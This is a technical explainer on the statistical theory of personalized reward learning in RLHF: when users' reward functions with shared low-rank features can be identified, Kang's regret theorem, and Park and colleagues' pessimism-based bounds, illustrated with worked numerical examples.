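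Whether this is possible depends on what Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension. This is the size of the largest collection of prompts, each with two responses, on which the class can produce every pattern of preferences. That means that whichever response one names as the good one in each pair, some reward function in the class agrees with all of the choices. They prove that a class is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. The class of all good-or-bad reward functions on infinitely many prompts certainly contains the true reward function, but it is not learnable.

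One of their examples shows that a developer can choose good responses without knowing the reward function. Each prompt has two possible responses, y and y′. Every reward function in the class marks y as good, while y′ may be good or bad, independently at each prompt. A developer can return y whenever the batch contains it and y′ otherwise. This requires no training data, provided that the batch is large enough to contain a good response. Yet no finite amount of data reveals whether y′ is good at a prompt that the data don't cover. Fitting a reward function first can lead to worse choices. A function that marks y′ as good at all unseen prompts can fit the data perfectly, and a developer who uses it and breaks ties in favor of y′ will return bad responses.

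### What unlimited data leaves open

Suppose realizability holds, the choice model is right, and every user answers as many comparisons as the developer likes. The reward is identifiable if these data would single out one member of the class. In general they would not, and some of the remaining ambiguity matters more than the rest.

Comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt and user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) shows that this ambiguity is harmless for serving a user. Adding c to all rewards for one prompt leaves the top response unchanged, and it multiplies every e^(reward/τ) in the policy formula by the same number, which cancels in the rescaling. Kang removes the ambiguity by shifting each reward so that its average under the starting model is zero. The constants do matter when a developer compares users, for example to find a policy that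 is best for the worst-off user. Adding 10 to one user's rewards can change who is worst off, and the developer can't determine from the recorded choices whether to add it.

The shared features are also still subject to the invertible mixing described earlier. For example, the reward 3 × length + formality equals 2A + C, where A = length + formality and C = length − formality. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the data identify users' reward functions and the space that the features span, but no individual feature. Their conclusion about the reward functions, which are what matter for the users in the data, is right apart from the constants. The data identify the span only under a further condition on how users differ.

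### When nobody in the data cares about a feature

Let the fixed features be length, formality and humour, each varying independently of the others, and let the rank be 2. The true shared features are length and formality. Every training user, however, has a weight of zero on formality, so the true rewards are

rᵢ*(x, y) = wᵢ × length(x, y).

Realizability holds, but a model whose shared features are length and humour gives each training user the same reward function as the true model does, with a weight of zero on humour. The two models therefore have equal likelihoods on any dataset these users could produce, so the developer could not determine which second feature is right even with a million comparisons from each user.

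None of this hurts the training users, whose reward functions the developer recovers in full. But a new user might have the reward 2 × formality. If the developer keeps length and humour as the fixed features, the best weights for this user are zero on both. When two responses differ by one unit of formality, the user picks the more formal one 88% of the time, but the model predicts 50%. More comparisons from this user don't help while the features stay fixed, because the class that remains after training doesn't contain the user's reward function, even though the true class does.

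The same thing can happen when everyone cares about both features. If the training users' weights are (2, 1), (4, 2) and (1, 0.5), they all trade length against formality at the same rate, and the developer can learn only the combination 2 × length + formality from their data. The developer needs users who weight the features in different proportions. With a rank of k, this means at least k users whose weights are linearly independent.

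Park and colleagues ask for more than this bare minimum. Their diversity assumption concerns the matrix whose N columns are the true user weights, and it requires that

(k-th largest singular value)² ≥ c × N/k

for some constant c > 0. Singular values measure how far the weights extend in different directions. The condition amounts to picking any direction in the space of weights, squaring each user's component along it, adding up over users, and getting at least cN/k. Suppose that k is 2, half of 100 users have weights (1, 0) and the other half have (0, 1). The smallest such sum is 50, which is exactly N/k. If 99 users have weights (1, 0) and one has (0, 1), the weights still span both directions, but the smallest sum is 1. A population that grew while keeping its single lover of formality would violate the assumption for every fixed c.

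Liu and colleagues use nearly the same quantity, the squared k-th singular value divided by N, but interpret it in the opposite way. They take a large value to mean that users are similar, and conclude that similarity makes the shared factor easier to estimate. This seems mistaken. If the parameter matrices have one column and all users are identical, only the first singular value is above zero. For any k of 2 or more, their quantity is then zero, and their bound, which divides by it, is useless. They are right that users should vary little outside the k directions, but variation within those directions helps in both analyses.

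Diversity alone doesn't determine the features when ψ is a flexible function, so Park and colleagues add a uniqueness assumption. Under this assumption, if two feature functions ψ and ψ′, each with suitable weights, give nearly the same rewards on average for a diverse set of users, then there is a single orthonormal matrix P (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) for which ψ and Pψ′ nearly agree on every response. Assuming realizability, diversity and uniqueness, they prove that the learned features approach the true ones up to multiplication by such a matrix.

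Uniqueness provably holds for linear features with orthonormal rows if the fixed features vary in every direction. The uniqueness assumption is much less plausible for neural networks. It requires that two networks that agree on average also agree everywhere, but two networks can agree on ordinary responses and differ on rare ones.

### Kang's theorem

Park and colleagues require diversity in all k directions, including directions that would never change which response a user likes best. Kang states a weaker condition, based on what is needed for recommendations to be right.

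The developer learns online, while serving a fixed, finite set of users. In each round, a random user arrives with a random prompt, the current policy generates K responses, and the user picks one. The developer refits the shared features and all the weights by maximum likelihood, then updates the policy with the same exponential formula as in standard RLHF, with η in place of 1/τ. The method is greedy, meaning it never shows a response just to learn about it. Its regret in one round is the true reward of the user's best response minus the true reward of the response the current estimate ranks first, averaged over users and prompts. Kang sums this regret over T rounds.

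Kang assumes realizability and two further conditions. First, the parameter set is closed and bounded, and rewards vary continuously. Second, there is a reward gap, meaning that for every member of the class, and for almost every user and prompt, one response's reward exceeds every other response's by at least some fixed Δ > 0.

This gap condition is demanding, because two versions of an answer that differ by a synonym would have to differ in reward by Δ if one of them were the best. Kang argues that people can't judge such small differences reliably, so it is natural to treat the two versions as one response. The condition also excludes the usual class of all weights up to length B, which contains a user with zero weights who is indifferent to everything. It rules out near-ties as well, so a class that satisfies it can't pass smoothly from users who prefer one response to users who prefer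 another.

Because of the gap Δ, two members of the class recommend the same responses if their rewards differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere. A closed and bounded class can contain only finitely many members that are further apart from each other than this, so it produces only finitely many different sets of recommendations. One-round regret is therefore either zero or at least some fixed ε > 0.

Kang defines diversity through rivals to the truth. A rival is a member of the class that gives every user nearly the true weights, within a distance s, but has different shared features, and whose recommendations cost users at least ε on average. Let g(x, y) be the difference between the rival's features and the true ones. The condition is that

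average over users, prompts and responses of ⟨wᵢ*, g(x, y)⟩²

stays above some positive number for all rivals as s shrinks to zero, whichever member of the class is the truth. The expression measures how much the change of features alters users' rewards. Kang calls the condition decision-relevant because it ignores changes that leave recommendations alone. It holds whenever the users' weights span all k directions.

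If the condition holds, Kang proves that total regret stays below a fixed number however long the process runs. The proof has four steps:

1. A member of the class that recommends wrong responses costs at least ε in a round.
2. By diversity, any such member also predicts choices worse than the truth does, by at least a fixed amount in average loss.
3. The policy never departs from the starting model by more than a fixed factor, so the responses it shows still reveal part of this difference.
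4. The probability that maximum likelihood selects a bad member therefore falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and the sum of these probabilities is finite.

The fixed number can be enormous. The theorem's formula allows for more than a trillion rounds before the exponential decline takes effect if rewards lie between −2 and 2, η is 1, users choose between two responses, and the difference in average loss is 0.1. The result concerns the shape of the regret curve, and a developer can't use it to plan how much data to collect.

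If diversity fails, the companion theorem shows that for any learner whose policy stays within the same factor of the starting model, some truth in the class makes total regret at least a constant times log T. The proof compares two possible truths that lead to almost the same choices but different recommendations. Until the learner has enough data to distinguish them, it must be wrong under one of them. This lower bound grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand rounds and a million.

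Kang calls diversity necessary and sufficient on the basis of these two theorems, but the paper's own conditions already guarantee it. In the appendix, Kang proves from the bounded class and the reward gap alone that every member of the class that gives wrong recommendations predicts choices worse by a fixed amount. Kang also proves there that such an amount exists exactly when diversity holds. The lower bound requires diversity to fail, so it applies to no class that meets the paper's conditions.

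In the two-feature example, when all users care only about length, mistaking formality for humour changes nobody's reward, so it can't change a recommendation. Kang's condition holds there even though the weights don't span both directions. A change of features that barely alters the current users' rewards is also too small to overcome the reward gap. For a fixed set of users, then, realizability and the two further conditions already give bounded regret. Kang's result for data collected in advance fits this reading, since it doesn't assume diversity and still shows that the probability of any wrong recommendation falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Diversity may still affect how long the early phase lasts, but it is clearly needed only for future users, whom this theorem doesn't cover.

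Kang also ran simulations with 10 users and 10 shared features. Each user had 100 prompts, with 100 candidate responses per prompt. The simulations were set up with a gap of about 1 between the best response and the next best, and the learner fitted a model of the same form as the true one. In each round, a user compared one response from the current policy with one drawn at random. Kang ran the process once for each of three values of η.

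| η | Total regret after 200,000 rounds | Total regret after 400,000 rounds | Last round with any regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

Regret nearly stops growing, as the theorem predicts, and does so far sooner than its formula guarantees. But these runs had as many features as users, so each user could have a private feature, and the results provide little evidence about sharing. A second set of simulations used comparisons collected in advance, again with 10 features, and 10, 50 and 100 users. Average regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of comparisons in all three cases. Kang reports no run in which users' weights fail to span the features, so the simulations don't test what diversity contributes.

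## Fitting all users together when the assumption holds

Kang's theorem limits total regret but doesn't give developers a usable estimate of how much data to collect. For data collected in advance, Park and colleagues prove a bound on the loss in terms of the number of users, the comparisons per user and the rank. They assume realizability, a known link between rewards and choices, and the diversity and uniqueness conditions described above. One term of the bound comes from estimating the shared features and shrinks as users join. Another comes from estimating a user's own weights and shrinks only with more comparisons from that user.

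### The algorithm

Let N be the number of users and n the number of comparisons from each. Algorithm 1 in the paper takes the comparisons, labelled by user, and returns one policy per user.

1. Choose the feature function ψ and all the user weights together, with ‖wᵢ‖ ≤ B, to maximise the joint likelihood. With the Bradley–Terry model, this means maximising the sum over all users and all their comparisons of log σ(⟨ψ(chosen) − ψ(rejected), wᵢ⟩).
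2. Form a confidence set. It contains every list of reward functions in the class whose reward gaps are close to the fitted ones. For each user, the mean squared difference between the two sets of gaps, over that user's recorded pairs, may not exceed a tolerance ζ.
3. For each user, choose the policy π with the best worst case over the confidence set, meaning the one that maximises

min over r in the set of [J(π; rᵢ) − J(μ; rᵢ)].

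Here J(π; rᵢ) is the average reward of the policy's responses under rᵢ, and μ is a reference distribution of responses, such as one that supplied the recorded pairs. Subtracting J(μ; rᵢ) cancels the constant that comparisons can't determine.

One user's data helps fit other users' reward functions only in step 1. User 17's comparisons determine user 17's weights, but they also influence ψ, which is part of every user's reward function.

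An example with known features illustrates steps 2 and 3. Suppose one user's recorded pairs always differ by one unit of formality and a tenth of a unit of humour, and the more formal response is the funnier one half the time. The fitted weights are 1 for formality and 1.5 for humour, and ζ is 0.04, so a candidate's gaps may differ from the fitted ones by up to 0.2 in root mean square. The confidence set then contains formality weights from 0.8 to 1.2. Its humour weights range more widely, from −0.5 to 3.5, because an error in the humour weight changes the recorded gaps only a tenth as much.

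Suppose one policy adds a unit of formality to the reference responses and another adds a unit of humour. The fitted reward rises by 1 for the formal policy and by 1.5 for the humorous one. But humour might lower the user's reward by 0.5, while formality raises it by at least 0.8, so step 3 ranks the formal policy higher. Theorists call this rule pessimism, and step 3 uses it in place of the distance penalty in standard RLHF. Liu and colleagues note that their version of the rule reduces to maximising the fitted reward if the confidence set contains only that reward.

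Even with very little data, pessimism ensures that a user whose true reward is in the set does at least as well as under μ, provided that some available policy reproduces μ. Such a policy scores exactly zero under every reward function in the set, so the chosen policy's worst-case score is at least zero.

Park and colleagues take this minimum over the reward functions that one user might have, which protects each user against mistakes in the estimate of their own reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) takes a minimum over groups of people instead. It also fits shared and group-specific parameters by maximum likelihood, but then trains one policy to protect the group with the lowest average reward.

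### Where the proof uses realizability

If realizability holds, the true rewards are among the candidates in step 1. The fitted rewards maximise the likelihood over all candidates, so their likelihood is at least as high as that of the true rewards. The proof uses this to bound the user's loss.

A wrong candidate seldom has a higher likelihood than the truth. Suppose a user picks the better response with probability q, and a candidate predicts p. After n such comparisons, the probability that the candidate's likelihood matches or exceeds the truth's is at most

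(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))ⁿ.

For q = 88% and p = 50%, the expression in brackets is 0.908, so after 50 comparisons the probability is below 1%. But a class contains many wrong candidates, and any of them could match the truth by chance. With a million candidates this wrong, it takes about 190 comparisons to bring the chance of any match below 1%. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. An infinite class needs brackets in place of single candidates, so the bound contains the logarithm of the bracketing number.

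The fitted choice probabilities are therefore close to the true ones. Averaged over users and comparisons, their squared error is at most a constant times log(M/δ)/(N × n), where M is the bracketing number and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Because the logistic function is strictly increasing, the fitted reward gaps are also close to the true ones. The function's slope is 1/4 near a gap of zero, so an error of one percentage point in the probability means an error of 0.04 in the gap.

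A bound on the average error over users only weakly limits the error for any one user. In the earlier example with 4,096 fixed features, 1,000 users and a rank of 8, log M is about 40,768 if we drop constants and logarithmic factors. With 50 comparisons per user, the average bound is 40,768/50,000, or about 0.8. If all the error fell on one user, the bound for that user would be a thousand times larger, about 815.

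Diversity and uniqueness rule this out, because they bring the learned features close to the true ones. Fitting a user's weights is then nearly an ordinary regression on k known features. Park and colleagues also analyse a version whose confidence set contains every list of rewards with a joint likelihood close to the maximum. The guarantee for that version requires realizability but not diversity or uniqueness.

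The remaining step is to get from rewards to policies. Let V(π; r) = J(π; r) − J(μ; r) be the advantage of a policy π over the reference μ under reward r. Let r* be the user's true reward, π̂ the chosen policy, and π_tar any target policy we want to compare it with, such as the best one.

1. V(π̂; r*) is at least the minimum of V(π̂; r) over the confidence set, because r* is in the set.
2. That minimum is at least the minimum of V(π_tar; r), because π̂ has the best worst case of all policies.
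3. The user's loss, V(π_tar; r*) − V(π̂; r*), is therefore at most the largest value of V(π_tar; r*) − V(π_tar; r) over the set.

The last line no longer contains the chosen policy, so the loss depends only on how much the reward functions in the set differ on the target. The data therefore need to be informative about the target, but not about every policy the algorithm might have chosen. In the example, any two formality weights in the set differ by at most 0.4, so the user loses at most 0.4 compared with the formal policy, but could lose as much as 4 compared with the humorous policy.

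The proof relies on realizability twice, once for the likelihood and once in the first line of this chain. If r* were outside the confidence set, the worst case over the set would no longer be a lower bound on what the user gets, and the user could end up with a policy worse than the reference.

### When a policy leaves the data

The reward functions in the confidence set nearly agree on the recorded pairs, but the loss depends on the target policy's responses. Park and colleagues connect the two with a concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the data cover the target. For a candidate r, let the error on a pair be the true reward gap minus the gap under r. The coefficient is

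C = the largest value, over all r in the class, of (average error on pairs of a target response and a reference response) / √(average squared error on recorded pairs),

or zero if that value is negative.

For the formal policy in the example, C is 1, because the recorded pairs differ in formality as much as the target and the reference do. For the humorous policy, a candidate whose humour weight is wrong by 1 has an error of 1 on the target but only 0.1 on the recorded pairs, so C is 10. The bound on the loss is proportional to C and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so the humorous policy needs 100 times as many comparisons as the formal one for the same guarantee. If the recorded pairs never differed in humour, C would be infinite and no amount of data would help.

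This is a realistic worry for chatbots, because developers often collect comparisons between one model's responses and then train a policy towards responses that model rarely gave. Data that covers the old responses well can still cover the policy the developer hopes to find very poorly.

A small reward class helps here as well. C is a maximum over the class, so removing reward functions can lower it but never raise it, as long as the true reward stays in the class. A candidate with 4,096 free weights can be wrong in thousands of directions that the data barely cover, compared with only eight directions in total for a candidate that uses eight known features.

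### How much data sharing saves

Theorem 3.1 bounds each user's loss compared with a target policy. For the Bradley–Terry model, leaving out constants, the bound is of the order

C × κ × √( k × log(M/δ)/(N × n) + (k + log(N/δ))/n ).

The factor κ, discussed below, depends on the range of the rewards. The first term under the square root comes from learning the shared features from all N × n comparisons. The second comes from learning one user's k weights from only that user's n comparisons, and it includes a logarithm that makes the guarantee hold for all N users at once.

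The extra k in the first term comes from the diversity condition. The corresponding term in Liu and colleagues' bound contains the factor N/(k-th largest singular value)², which Park and colleagues' diversity assumption keeps below a constant times k. A direction is hard to learn when users differ little along it, and the factor k allows for the least varied population the assumption permits.

If a developer fits each user separately on all d fixed features, the matching term is d/n. For 1,000 users, 50 comparisons each, 4,096 features and a rank of 8, dropping constants, logarithms, C and κ gives:

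- shared features: 8 × 40,768/50,000 = 6.5
- one user's own weights: 8/50 = 0.16
- a separate fit: 4,096/50 = 82

The total with sharing is about one-twelfth of the total for a separate fit. The bound on the loss scales with the square root of the total, so it is about 3.5 times smaller. Almost all of the total with sharing comes from the shared features, so at this size a developer would gain more from recruiting users than from refining the fit of individual weights. The next table shows results for different numbers of users, still with 50 comparisons per user.

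| Users | Shared features | One user's own weights | Separate fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 526 | 0.16 | 82 |
| 100 | 54 | 0.16 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 0.16 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 0.16 | 82 |
| No limit | 1.3 | 0.16 | 82 |

Sharing gives the smaller total when there are at least 66 users. That threshold doesn't depend on n, because every term is proportional to 1/n. With ten users, the bound is smaller for separate fits, but both values are far too large to guarantee anything.

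These numbers are useful for comparing requirements, but not for predicting losses. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 2, so a bound above 2 is uninformative. With 1,000 users, reducing the total inside the square root to 0.25 would require about 1,340 comparisons from each user if the fits share features, or about 16,400 if each user is fit separately. Both are far more than the 15 comparisons available for the median held-out PRISM user.

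Liu and colleagues summarise Park and colleagues' result as requiring (dk + Nk)/(Nε) comparisons per user, times a logarithm, for a loss of at most ε. This looks too low, because it leaves out the factor k from the diversity condition and has ε where it should have ε². The bound on the loss is a square root, so halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons.

The worked numbers also depend on another condition. The algorithm measures distances between reward functions on recorded pairs, but the guarantee concerns fresh pairs. Liu and colleagues, whose proof also uses pessimism, therefore assume uniform concentration, which means that with enough data, the mean squared difference on the recorded pairs is at least 0.9 times the true average for every two reward functions in the class at once. They consider this mild. But if it has to hold for a single user's data, 50 comparisons can't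 satisfy it with 4,096 linear features that vary independently, because two reward functions can agree on all 50 pairs and differ elsewhere. Other users' comparisons rule out many of these alternatives, and a proof that used this could require less data from each user. Without such a proof, the comparison of 6.7 with 82 shows how the terms of the bound scale, but it isn't a guarantee at 50 comparisons.

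### Decisive users make the bound worse

The factor κ converts errors in choice probabilities into errors in reward gaps. If rewards lie between −R and R, gaps lie between −2R and 2R. The logistic function is flattest at the ends of that range, and κ is the inverse of its slope there:

κ = 2 + e^(2R) + e^(−2R).

This is 9.5 at R = 1 and 405 at R = 3. When a user's rewards for two responses differ by 6, the user picks the better one 99.75% of the time. If a developer's estimate of that probability is off by 0.1 percentage points, the estimate of the reward gap is off by about 0.4.

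The required number of comparisons grows with κ², so going from R = 1 to R = 3 multiplies it by about 1,800. A developer who wants realizability to hold for decisive users has to allow a large R, which makes the guarantee much weaker for everyone, including users who are seldom sure. In practice the loss of accuracy should be much milder, because κ is based on the flattest slope, and most pairs in a dataset have rewards closer together, where the slope is steeper.

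Park and colleagues define κ as the inverse of the smallest slope, but for the Bradley–Terry model they then set it equal to η, which is the slope itself. With that value, κ would be 1/405 at R = 3, and the term for shared features would shrink as users became more decisive. The proof requires the inverse, as in the definition. The latest posted version, from May 2024, still has the slip.

### Why a developer can't calculate the guarantee

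Even with the right κ, a developer can't calculate the bound for a real system. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the obstacles for bounds of this type. The bracketing number of a neural network is unknown. The coverage coefficient depends on the true reward function, which the developer is trying to learn, and on a maximum over the whole class. The paper also points out that restricting the class to reduce its complexity may exclude the true reward.

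They bound the error in the parameters instead, and use a linear approximation around the fitted parameters to remove the unknown true ones. For nonlinear reward functions, an earlier bound by other researchers had a term that stayed above zero however much data there was, and theirs has no such term. They still assume realizability, and they also require that any small change to the parameters alter some reward gap in the recorded pairs.

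Shared features don't meet that requirement if the developer treats ψ and the weights as free parameters, because the invertible mixing described earlier changes the parameters without changing any reward gap. To meet it, the developer would first have to choose one version of the features. Separate linear fits also don't meet the requirement whenever a user has fewer comparisons than there are features.

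The linear version of their bound does apply to one user if the eight shared features are already known and the pairs vary in all eight directions. It limits the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps on the recorded pairs to

κ × √( (k + 2√(k × log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ))/n ).

With k = 8, n = 50, R = 1 and δ = 5%, the bound is 6.9, which is uninformative because two gaps between −2 and 2 can't differ by more than 4. Lowering the bound to 0.5 would take about 9,500 comparisons from this user.

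The usual large-sample approximation is much less pessimistic, putting the typical error at √(k/(n × s)), where s is the average slope of the logistic function on the recorded pairs. With s = 0.2, the error is about 0.9 after 50 comparisons. This is still large compared with gaps of at most 2, and it remains even when other users' comparisons have determined the features perfectly.

### What no method can avoid

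Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. In Theorem 3.3, Park and colleagues consider any learning method whatever and populations in which every user's coverage coefficient is at most Λ. They prove that, once n is large enough, some such population leaves a user with a loss of at least a constant times

Λ × √(k/n).

This is because even if the method is given the true shared features, it must still learn the user's k weights. If these are unrelated to anyone else's, other people's choices carry no information about them, and the problem becomes an ordinary regression with k unknowns and n noisy answers.

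The upper bound doesn't quite match the lower bound. As the number of users grows without limit, log M/N approaches k, so the term for shared features approaches k²/n, which is the 1.3 in the last row of the table. The upper bound is proportional to k/√n and the lower bound to √(k/n). They differ by a factor of √k, or 2.8 for a rank of 8, so the upper bound needs eight times as many comparisons to reach the same value. This treats the reward range as a constant and assumes many more users than fixed features. With 1,000 users and 4,096 features, the totals under the square roots are 6.7 and 0.16, so the two bounds differ by a factor of 6.5, ignoring κ.

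With joint maximum likelihood, part of the term for shared features may reflect a real error that remains even with infinitely many users. Statisticians have long known that when each person has their own parameters and gives only a few answers, the estimates of shared parameters can converge to the wrong values as more people join. In a standard example, each person makes two choices. The reward gap is aᵢ in the first and aᵢ + b in the second, where b is the same for everyone. If a statistician fits b and all the aᵢ together, the estimate of b approaches 2b as the number of people grows. The bias shrinks when each person answers more questions, so adding users can't fully replace collecting more comparisons from each user, even for learning what users share.

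### What gradient training doesn't guarantee

The theorem describes the exact maximum of the joint likelihood and the exact worst case over the confidence set. Ordinary training computes neither.

The joint likelihood isn't concave in the features and weights together, because the reward multiplies one by the other. Gradient training may therefore stop at a point where the likelihood is lower than that of the true rewards, and then the first step of the proof fails. A small shortfall would add only a small amount to the bound, but a developer can't measure the shortfall without knowing the true rewards.

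Developers also lower the training likelihood on purpose, by stopping early or penalising large weights, to reduce overfitting. When LoRe overfitted in the tests by Eldagla and colleagues, its training likelihood was probably higher than that of the true reward functions, which is all the first step requires. With so little data per parameter, the theorem's bound is too large to rule out such a result. A heavier penalty improved predictions, but the theorem doesn't cover the estimate it produces.

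The worst case over the confidence set is harder still. For linear rewards on fixed features, the minimum has a formula. If the set limits the mean squared difference in reward gaps to ζ, and the bound on the weights doesn't interfere, a policy's lowest possible advantage over the reference is

⟨h, ŵ⟩ − √ζ × √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h).

Here ŵ holds the fitted weights, h is the average difference in features between the policy's responses and the reference responses, and Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the recorded pairs, where z is the difference in features between the two responses in a pair. The second part penalizes moving in directions that the data cover poorly. In the example with formality and humour, the penalty is 0.2 for a unit of formality and 2 for a unit of humour, which gives the same worst cases as before, 0.8 and −0.5.

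*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses this connection to justify a practical penalty. Its argument that the penalty is equivalent to pessimism assumes that the reward is linear, that the compared responses are drawn independently from the starting model, and that the features average zero. Under those assumptions, Σ is twice the covariance of the features, so the penalty measures how unusual a response is for the starting model. But the argument takes the features as given, and a joint fit has to learn them from the same comparisons.

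For a neural network whose features are also uncertain, no such formula is available, and the confidence set contains every network whose reward gaps are close enough on the recorded pairs. Developers usually train several reward models instead and lower the score of responses on which the models disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives several such heuristics from one formula. With τ as the weight of the distance penalty in standard RLHF, the adjusted reward is

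−τ × log(average of e^(−r/τ) over the plausible rewards r).

If the plausible rewards follow a normal distribution, the adjusted reward equals their mean minus their variance/(2τ). With τ = 1, a unit of formality (standard deviation 0.2) scores 0.98 and a unit of humour (standard deviation 2) scores −0.5, so formality again scores higher. As τ grows, the adjusted reward approaches the mean, and as τ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest plausible reward. Earlier methods that average the models, take their minimum or subtract a tuned multiple of the variance are limits or approximations of this rule.

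To use the formula, someone still has to supply the distribution of plausible rewards. Several reward models built on the same pretrained model and the same comparisons may all miss the same feature. Their scores would then be close to one another even on responses they all score wrongly, so the penalty would be small where it should be large. The formula doesn't ensure that the true reward is among the plausible ones, which the proof by Park and colleagues requires.

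Park and colleagues themselves ran their experiments without pessimism. On Reddit summaries, Liu and colleagues report a modest benefit from sharing across users. Their method predicted 74.65% of choices with Llama-3 8B, against 73.25% for the best competing method, and 66.93% against 66.13% with the smaller GPT-J 6B. These results are evidence for fitting users jointly, but they measure only how well the fitted rewards predict choices, so they don't test whether pessimistic policies serve users better.

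## Adding users who gave no training data

A joint fit estimates weights only for the users whose comparisons it includes, and most people who use a chatbot won't be among them. Refitting the whole model whenever somebody joins would take a lot of computation. If the shared features already describe what people disagree about, the developer can keep them fixed and estimate only the new user's weights.

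### Fitting one user on frozen features

Park and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 2. It takes a set of comparisons from one new user and the feature function ψ̂ from the joint fit.

1. Keep ψ̂ fixed and choose the weights w₀, with ‖w₀‖ ≤ B, that make the new user's choices most probable.
2. Form a confidence set of reward functions whose gaps on this user's recorded pairs are close to the fitted ones. The candidates may use features other than ψ̂, which is itself only an estimate.
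3. Choose the policy with the best worst case over that set, measured against a reference distribution of responses as before.

With the Bradley–Terry model, step 1 is logistic regression with k unknowns. Suppose the shared features are formality and length. In ten comparisons the responses differ only in formality, by one unit, and the user picks the more formal one eight times. In ten others they differ only in length, by one unit, and the user picks the longer one three times. The fitted weights are ln(8/2) = 1.39 for formality and ln(3/7) = −0.85 for length. Other users' weights don't change. The standard errors are about 0.8 and 0.7, so after twenty comparisons the developer can't be sure that this user prefers shorter responses.

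Instead of training a separate policy for the user in step 3, the chatbot can generate several responses and return the one with the highest fitted reward for that user. Barreto and colleagues did this in their experiments.

Theorem 3.2 bounds the new user's loss compared with a target policy. In the notation of the earlier bound, and again leaving out constants, it is of the order

C × κ × √( k × log(M/δ)/(N × n) + (k + log(1/δ))/n ).

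The only change to the bound is that log(1/δ) replaces log(N/δ), because the guarantee now has to hold for one user instead of all N. The bound is therefore no looser for a user added after training. With k = 8, 1,000 training users and δ = 5%, the numerator of the second term falls from 17.9 to 11.0.

The theorem assumes that the new user makes as many comparisons as each training user did. Park and colleagues note that their analysis extends to unequal numbers, in which case the own-weights term should depend on the new user's count. In the earlier example with 4,096 fixed features and 50 comparisons per training user, a new user who makes only ten comparisons has an own-weights term of 8/10 = 0.8 instead of 0.16. The features term stays at 6.5 however many comparisons the new user makes.

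### What the new user must satisfy

Theorem 3.2 lists diversity, uniqueness and uniform concentration among its assumptions, but not realizability. Its guarantee still makes sense only if realizability holds for both the training users and the new user. The algorithm estimates the new user's true weights w₀*, which exist only if that user's reward is a weighted sum of the true shared features. The proof that the learned features approach the true ones assumes realizability for the training users.

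A short calculation shows why this is enough. For any two responses, let z* be the difference in their true features and ẑ the difference in their learned features. If the joint fit succeeded, z* is close to Pẑ for some orthonormal matrix P. The new user's true reward gap is then

⟨z*, w₀*⟩ = ⟨ẑ, Pᵀw₀*⟩ + ⟨z* − Pẑ, w₀*⟩.

The first part is a reward gap that the developer can fit with the frozen features, using the weights Pᵀw₀*. The second part is at most B times the error in the features. Comparisons from the new user reduce the error in the fitted weights, but only more training data can reduce the error in the features.

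The guarantee can cover a new user who resembles no training user, as long as the training users together vary in all k directions. For example, if half the training users have weights (1, 0) and the other half have (0, 1), the guarantee covers someone with weights (−1, 2), provided that B is at least 2.24. The new user's choices must also follow the assumed link between rewards and choices, and their recorded pairs must cover the target policy.

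### New prompts and new users

A personalised reward model can generalise to new prompts from users in the training data, or to users outside the data. Barreto and colleagues call these intra-user and inter-user generalisation. They point out that the UltraFeedback test of Poddar and colleagues' encoder method measures only intra-user generalisation, because the same four simulated raters appear in training and testing.

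Their own analysis concerns the second, so it treats the raters as a random sample. A developer draws m raters from the population, and each makes n comparisons. They cap the log loss on each comparison at a large value and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. Proposition 1 takes one fixed model and compares its average loss on the data with its expected loss for a random member of the population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

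(1/(3m)) × [ g + √( g² + 18 × g × m × (V_within/n + V_between) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

V_within is the variance of the loss from one comparison to the next by the same user, averaged over users. V_between is the variance of users' expected losses, and it is large if the model predicts some people much better than others. The proof is short:

1. Average the n losses of each rater. The m averages are independent of one another, although a single rater's losses are not.
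2. Each average has variance V_within/n + V_between.
3. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far the mean of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, then gives the bound.

The mean over m raters with n comparisons each has variance V_within/(m × n) + V_between/m, so collecting more comparisons from the same raters reduces only the first term. The table shows the bound at 95% confidence with V_within = 0.05 and V_between = 0.01.

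| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.007 |

With 100 raters, going from 10,000 comparisons to infinitely many hardly lowers the bound, because the developer still knows only how well the model predicts those 100 people. Spreading the same 10,000 comparisons over 10,000 raters makes the bound about six times smaller.

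Proposition 2 applies when a developer has searched a class for the best-fitting model. It bounds that model's expected loss by the loss of the best model in the class, plus twice a similar expression, plus a small term for the coarseness of the covering. In that expression, g becomes ln(2 × covering number/δ), and the variances are those of the model whose loss varies most. For a class of a million models with the variances above, the excess loss is at most 0.28 with 100 raters and 0.03 with 10,000. This guarantee is agnostic and doesn't need realizability, because it compares the chosen model with the best one in the class.

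### Why one comparison per rater is a poor way to learn weights

Barreto and colleagues point out that, for a fixed budget, the bounds are smallest when every comparison comes from a different rater, though they add that this may not always be feasible. Even if it were feasible, it would be a bad design for learning user weights.

If no rater appears twice, the rater identifiers add no information, so the data have the same limits as the anonymous comparisons discussed earlier. Shared features describe which choices go together in the same person. One choice per person gives no evidence about this, because for almost any features, some weights will reproduce that choice.

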